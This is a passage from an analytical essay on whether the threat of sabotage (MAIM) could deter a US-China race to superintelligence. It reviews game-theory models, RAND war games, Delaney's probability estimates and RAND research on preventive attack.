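*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, includes sabotage as a choice. Root starts with the United States and China in a single prisoner's dilemma. They would have the highest economic growth if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other whether or not the other sabotages it, so the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

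Root then adds repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation to limit the spread of AGI becomes possible only when Root adds shared dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and loss of control. Abraham and colleagues agree about shared danger, but in their model repeated play can help countries cooperate.

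Root's result is consistent with the prediction by MAIM's advocates that states will sabotage each other's projects, but it does not show that the threat of sabotage deters. If sabotage is a state's best move whatever its rival does, the rival cannot avoid it by complying, and the equal-cost argument holds because of the saboteur's own incentives.

MAIM works only if sabotage is worthwhile against a state that is racing but not against one that has stopped. The shared dangers Root describes could help meet this condition, because a state that has stopped no longer adds to them.

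### What happens in war games

Exercises with human players can include confusion, misjudgement and bargaining, which these models leave out. Abecassis writes in an essay for MIRI that in the tabletop exercises *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the United States and China have commonly sabotaged each other covertly, and that both kept developing AI, but more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen an exercise in which espionage, cyberwarfare or even missile strikes halted AI development.

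This fits Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that sabotage can slow a determined state, but it gives little support to the idea that sabotage would make such a state stop. The sample is also limited, as Abecassis says. Even if sabotage halted development in one exercise out of five on average, someone who watched ten exercises would have an 11% chance of never seeing it happen.

Players have used force in other games. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game in which teams usually represent governments such as the United States and China. The game's developers say that governments that think they are falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI.

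*Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, a game RAND designed to study preventive attacks directly. The game is meant to explore when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, how their beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. The attacker may want to catch up or to protect its own lead, so the game covers more than the usual MAIM scenario, in which a follower restrains a leader. RAND describes its findings so far as "initial observations and hypotheses from early plays."

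Games like these cannot show how often real governments would attack or back down. The players risk nothing, and few of them have made such a decision in office. The designers also decide how well sabotage works. If the rules set the delay from a cyberattack at a few months, attacks will delay projects in every game, whether or not they would delay work at real data centres. A game that offers players a list of ways to sabotage a rival may also make them more willing to try it than a cabinet would be.

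Games are better at revealing options and misunderstandings that their designers had not considered. They could also test the equal-cost argument more directly than they have so far, if researchers ran the same scenario many times and changed only the threat. Some teams would risk losing only their AI programme, while others would also face punishment. Researchers would need about 40 plays of each version to have a good chance of detecting that punishment reduced the share of teams that raced from 80% to 50%. Even then, national leaders might respond to threats differently from the players.

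### Delaney's estimate of 25%

Delaney has put numbers on the three steps of the forecast that MAIM would restrain the United States.

| Judgement | Estimate | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% | Chinese leaders may find the idea too speculative |
| China then acts, and delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | Its institutions may find it hard to start such attacks |
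| The United States then backs down | 60% | Hawks may win the argument, or protected projects may carry on |

Delaney counts China as having lost nearly all its power if either the Communist Party falls or China is no longer a great power. The second judgement covers actions ranging from cyberattacks and cable cutting to assassinations of researchers, missile strikes and high-altitude nuclear explosions that would destroy electronics across the United States. Delaney thinks the milder actions are much more likely, though a war over Taiwan would make attacks on American soil seem less far-fetched. China might also see no need to attack if it decides it could keep up by copying or stealing American models.

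Multiplying the three estimates gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. Delaney describes this as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months. But under Delaney's definitions, the first two events alone would cause a six-month delay, and the chance of both is 42%. The 25% is the chance that China imposes such a delay and the United States then gives way.

Neither figure estimates the chance that a threat alone would deter the United States, because both cover only cases in which China acts. Delaney notes that if the American government expected to be attacked and then to back down, it might choose not to race visibly. That would be MAIM's greatest success, but the 25% does not include it.

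Delaney multiplies the estimates on the assumption that they are "largely independent," but also accepts that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. If China can predict the US response well, it will attack mostly when the United States would back down. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the United States would back down, and that China would attack 80% of the time when the United States would back down and 30% of the time when it would not. China then attacks 60% of the time overall, as Delaney estimates, but the United States backs down after 80% of those attacks, which raises the combined figure from 25% to 34%.

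Other connections between the judgements would lower it. If China needed missile strikes to cause a six-month delay, the United States might be much less willing to back down than after a cyberattack. If superintelligence could bring dominance, China would have more reason to attack, but the United States would also have more reason to continue.

Even without these connections, small changes in the estimates change the result considerably. If each estimate were 10 percentage points lower, the product would be 15%, and if each were 10 points higher, 39%. The estimates are one analyst's judgements, and nobody has a record of similar crises to check them against. They are most useful for showing where people disagree. For example, someone who thinks China would never attack a nuclear power can reject the second judgement and still accept the other two.

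### A lower estimate of the danger

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude that war is unlikely. They set out the factors that would push a state towards a preventive attack and apply them to three scenarios. They assume rapid progress towards AGI, so their conclusion does not depend on expecting the technology to stall. RAND's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. Patell and Guest place this work at the low end of opinion about the likelihood of preventive conflict and *Superintelligence Strategy* at the high end.

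This view differs from Delaney's partly because they estimate different things. Burdette and Demelash consider military action and war, while Delaney also counts cyberattacks and covert sabotage. Someone who expects plenty of hacking but almost no missile strikes could agree with both. But if hacking alone could rarely delay an AI programme by six months, the two views would be much harder to reconcile. Burdette and Demelash also call the probability "low in absolute terms" without giving a percentage in their summary, so the two estimates can't be compared exactly.

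In the newsletter *Import AI 430* (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, answers the RAND paper's question about whether the AI race makes war more likely with "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI." Clark sees a risk that advisers who explain to leaders how much AI could change the world will also persuade them that a rival's project is worth attacking. MAIM has the same problem, because the fear that leads a government to threaten sabotage also gives it a reason to race.

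Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This reverses the usual account of MAIM, in which the follower restrains the leader. One plausible explanation is that a state which already has AGI knows what it can do, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly must risk war based on a forecast.

An attack by the leader would be much harder to deter with promises of mutual restraint, because the leader would be demanding that its rival halt alone.

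A low probability of attack might mean that deterrence works, because states that believe one another's threats hold back and few attacks are needed. But it might also mean that governments would rarely carry out their threats, which could weaken deterrence. Suppose a successful race is worth 100 to a state, and halting and disruption are each worth 0. If the state thought there was only a 10% chance that its rival would attack, q would be 10% even if an attack were certain to succeed, and racing would have an expected value of 90.

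Delaney's higher estimate also leaves q far below the 90% in the earlier examples. If an American official treated 25% as the chance that China would end a US project, racing would be worth 75, and deterring it would take a punishment of more than 300, three times the value of success. Sanctions or the loss of some data centres would probably not be enough, but a serious risk of nuclear war might be.
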